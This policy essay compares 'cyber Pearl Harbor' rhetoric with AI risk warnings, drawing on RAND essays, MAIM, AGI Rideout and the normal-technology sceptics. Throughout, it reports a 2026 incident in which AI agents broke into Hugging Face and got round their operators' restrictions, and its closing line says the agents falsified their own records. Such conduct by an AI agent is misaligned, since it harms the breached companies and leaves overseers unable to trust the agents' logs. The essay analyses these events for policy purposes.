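### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

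Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, has warned since at least 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attacks on critical infrastructure would kill people and paralyse the country. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the phrase through American debate from 1991 until just before Russia's cyberattacks on the 2016 presidential election. They found that its meaning hardly changed in 25 years. Government officials did most to spread the idea. They were often vague about who would attack and often had no supporting evidence, but the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

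Russia's hackers then stole and leaked emails from Democratic Party officials rather than attacking power stations. In their summary of the study, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that constant worry about doomsday had made actual threats harder to see. They cite James Lewis, a Washington security analyst, who thought the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure, a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Meanwhile, ordinary losses continued, with about 3,800 reported data breaches exposing 4.1 billion records in the first half of 2019 alone.

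People who use such scenarios often mean well. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, attributes the scenarios partly to frustration that nobody is paying attention and partly to a belief that fear persuades better than a rational discussion of strategy.

Lawson and Middleton studied how people talked, so they can't show that the United States would have been ready for Russia's operation if officials had dropped the analogy. They also accept that attacks on infrastructure are a real concern. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, and an agency could reasonably have prepared for a similar attack as long as it also assigned some staff to consider the threat of stolen email.

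Warnings about AI share some of this history. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety fears have taken over public debate about AI at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. In September 2026, one trigger was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade." People who hear such warnings every year while life carries on as usual may well stop listening.

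The main difference is that claims about a cyber Pearl Harbor often lacked evidence, as Lawson and Middleton found, whereas the July 2026 break-in left logs that outsiders could examine. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The scenario helped the company recognise an AI agent, but it also wrongly suggested that an attacker had sent it.

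The incidents support a warning about agents that break into other people's systems much more strongly than they support one about extinction. People who use them for both are repeating the mistake of the cyber debate.

Preparing for the worst case also made this smaller attack harder to deal with. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face therefore couldn't use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The limits may still be worth having because they also hinder criminals, but whoever imposes them should have a quick way to exempt a company under attack.

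### Looking for an enemy

An article in The American Conservative about the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage operation discovered in 2020, argues that the real lesson of Pearl Harbor includes Japan's desperation to eliminate the United States as a threat to its operations in the Pacific. On this reading, a government that treats AI as a possible Pearl Harbor should also worry about acting as Japan did.

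Some proposals for AI already include striking first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Each government would have to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack, which would be very hard because experts can't agree on what AGI is, even when a company announces it. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that fear of a permanent advantage has led to calls for both an AGI "Manhattan Project" and military preemption.

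*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on this problem commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker couldn't test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. He worries more about small groups getting biological weapons.

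Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a government that fears a rival will soon be capable of one could launch a preventive attack. An exaggerated warning could therefore start a war over a weapon that doesn't exist. Mueller also points out that a government may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

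The Soviet Union's RYaN programme shows how a list of indicators can increase the danger. In 1981, the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, including lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, recalled that officers in London reported alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports then alarmed Moscow further.

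With AI, each side's precautions could match the warning signs the other watches for. If Washington moved its best researchers to a guarded site because it feared sabotage, Beijing might read the move as a sign of an approaching breakthrough and prepare to sabotage the work. American analysts could then take those preparations as evidence that the original fear was justified.

It is hard to tell how much safety warnings have contributed to the race so far. In September 2026, a month when worries about rogue agents dominated the news, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". But American officials were talking about a race with China long before that summer. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* is a clearer example of the link. It starts from the premise that AI is not simply a new tool and concludes that the West must keep control of AI's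 direction and not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up.

### Ways to warn without racing

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition is dangerous in itself because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after taking down the faulty server in July fits this description, though competition may not have been the reason. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Her remedy looks optimistic, since governments have good reasons to hide whether they think they are ahead or behind.

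Kreps's diagnosis is still an argument for good warning intelligence, which can also show that a rival is *not* about to win. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By September 1961, analysts had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. This removed one reason for panic, but it did not end the arms race, and the United States went on to build hundreds of missiles.

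Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, *AGI Rideout*, that would make early warning less critical. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Riding out a nuclear attack meant absorbing it before responding. A government with missiles hidden on submarines could do that, so it did not have to launch because of a warning that might be false. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live American warning system and made it look as if a massive Soviet attack was under way. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one.

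Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change. They aim neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. A government confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first or rush out an unsafe system. The strategy is less suited to domestic dangers. Data centres that can survive Chinese sabotage may also be harder to shut down when an American AI agent is running on them. Resilience plans therefore need to include a reliable way for the owner to switch them off.

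Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study how rivals might behave, and finds that shared risks such as misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A model like this can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise were also more willing to cooperate with China if they worried mainly about human safety.

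Officials' responses to a warning therefore depend a good deal on its content. An official who hears that China may soon have a wonder weapon will probably want to speed up AI development, while one who hears that neither country can reliably control its agents has some reason to talk to the other side. Traditional arms control would be difficult because civilian and military AI are often the same product. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems easier to distinguish. Such standards could reduce mistrust between governments, but they wouldn't stop a civilian agent from breaking into another company's systems.

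### The sceptics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that it is a separate species that people have to contain, and compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense.

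The incidents of 2026 changed part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They agree with AI safety researchers that preventing further incidents is urgent, but would put extra money into *control*, which limits what agents can do, rather than into *alignment*, which tries to give agents the right goals. They think that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will require further research.

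They say their *continuity hypothesis* has held up because the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If this pattern continues, it will help warning staff, because small incidents will come before large ones. But people only hear about the agents that get caught, and a more careful agent than the one in the Medicare breach might have escaped notice for much longer.

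Their position has continued to change. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and called advanced AI transformative, though they expect slow-moving institutions to limit the pace of change. They plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They also call resilience the most neglected defence, which brings them close to RAND's Rideout strategy.

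Lindsay is more hostile, comparing talk of AGI to religious prophecy, with a saviour for some and an apocalypse for others. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every mental ability, and puts the chance of it arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at roughly zero. He argues that computers "don't give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, and so can't supply the judgment and commitment that war requires. He also suggests that fear can benefit some businesses, since AI companies may welcome safety rules that keep out smaller competitors, and defence contractors can sell more weapons by raising the prospect of a Chinese victory.

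Lindsay is right that people who give warnings often have something to sell. A warning staff should ask about that, but an interested party can still be correct. His objection to AGI applies less well to agents, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing to care about anything or match people at everything. In November 2025, he listed the more ordinary problems he expected, such as overconfidence in AI, miscalculation in war and a financial crash. He did not list agents getting around their operators' restrictions, which became the most prominent AI security problem of the following summer.

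### AI failures as accidents

Jackson suggests people should expect "normal AI accidents". He takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures interact in ways nobody can foresee. The danger is greater if the parts are *tightly coupled*, meaning there is little slack to notice and correct an error. Companies are now putting AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, into systems that were already like this.

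The July break-in fits Perrow's description fairly well. The impossible tasks, the training to collaborate, the shared package server and the missing safeguards each had a sensible purpose or looked like a minor fault, but together they let hundreds of agents organise an attack. An investigator looking for an enemy would have missed these conditions, and an indicator for any one of them would have gone off constantly.

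The idea of surprise attack also focuses attention on a single catastrophe, whereas Jackson expects many losses of different sizes. Suppose AI agents cause 400 incidents a year that cost $25 million each. The total is $10 billion, but no single incident would require the president's urgent attention. Jackson lists leaked data, deleted code and false accusations among the failures that have already happened. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature governance for autonomous agents.

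Jackson also offers an argument for caution that appeals to officials who want to win. He thinks countries should compete on the net benefits of AI, after subtracting the damage it causes. In a hypothetical case, a country that gains $400 billion a year from AI and loses $100 billion to accidents will pull ahead of one that gains $500 billion and loses $300 billion, even if it started later. Backup systems and careful deployment could therefore be part of a competitive strategy.

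The word "accident" can make a company's choices sound like bad luck. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the phrase "rogue agents" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigations which focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the test environment and management's decisions, may help OpenAI defend itself. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Aviation investigators avoid much of this problem by asking who approved a faulty part as well as how it failed.

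They can also generally trust the flight recorder, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records.
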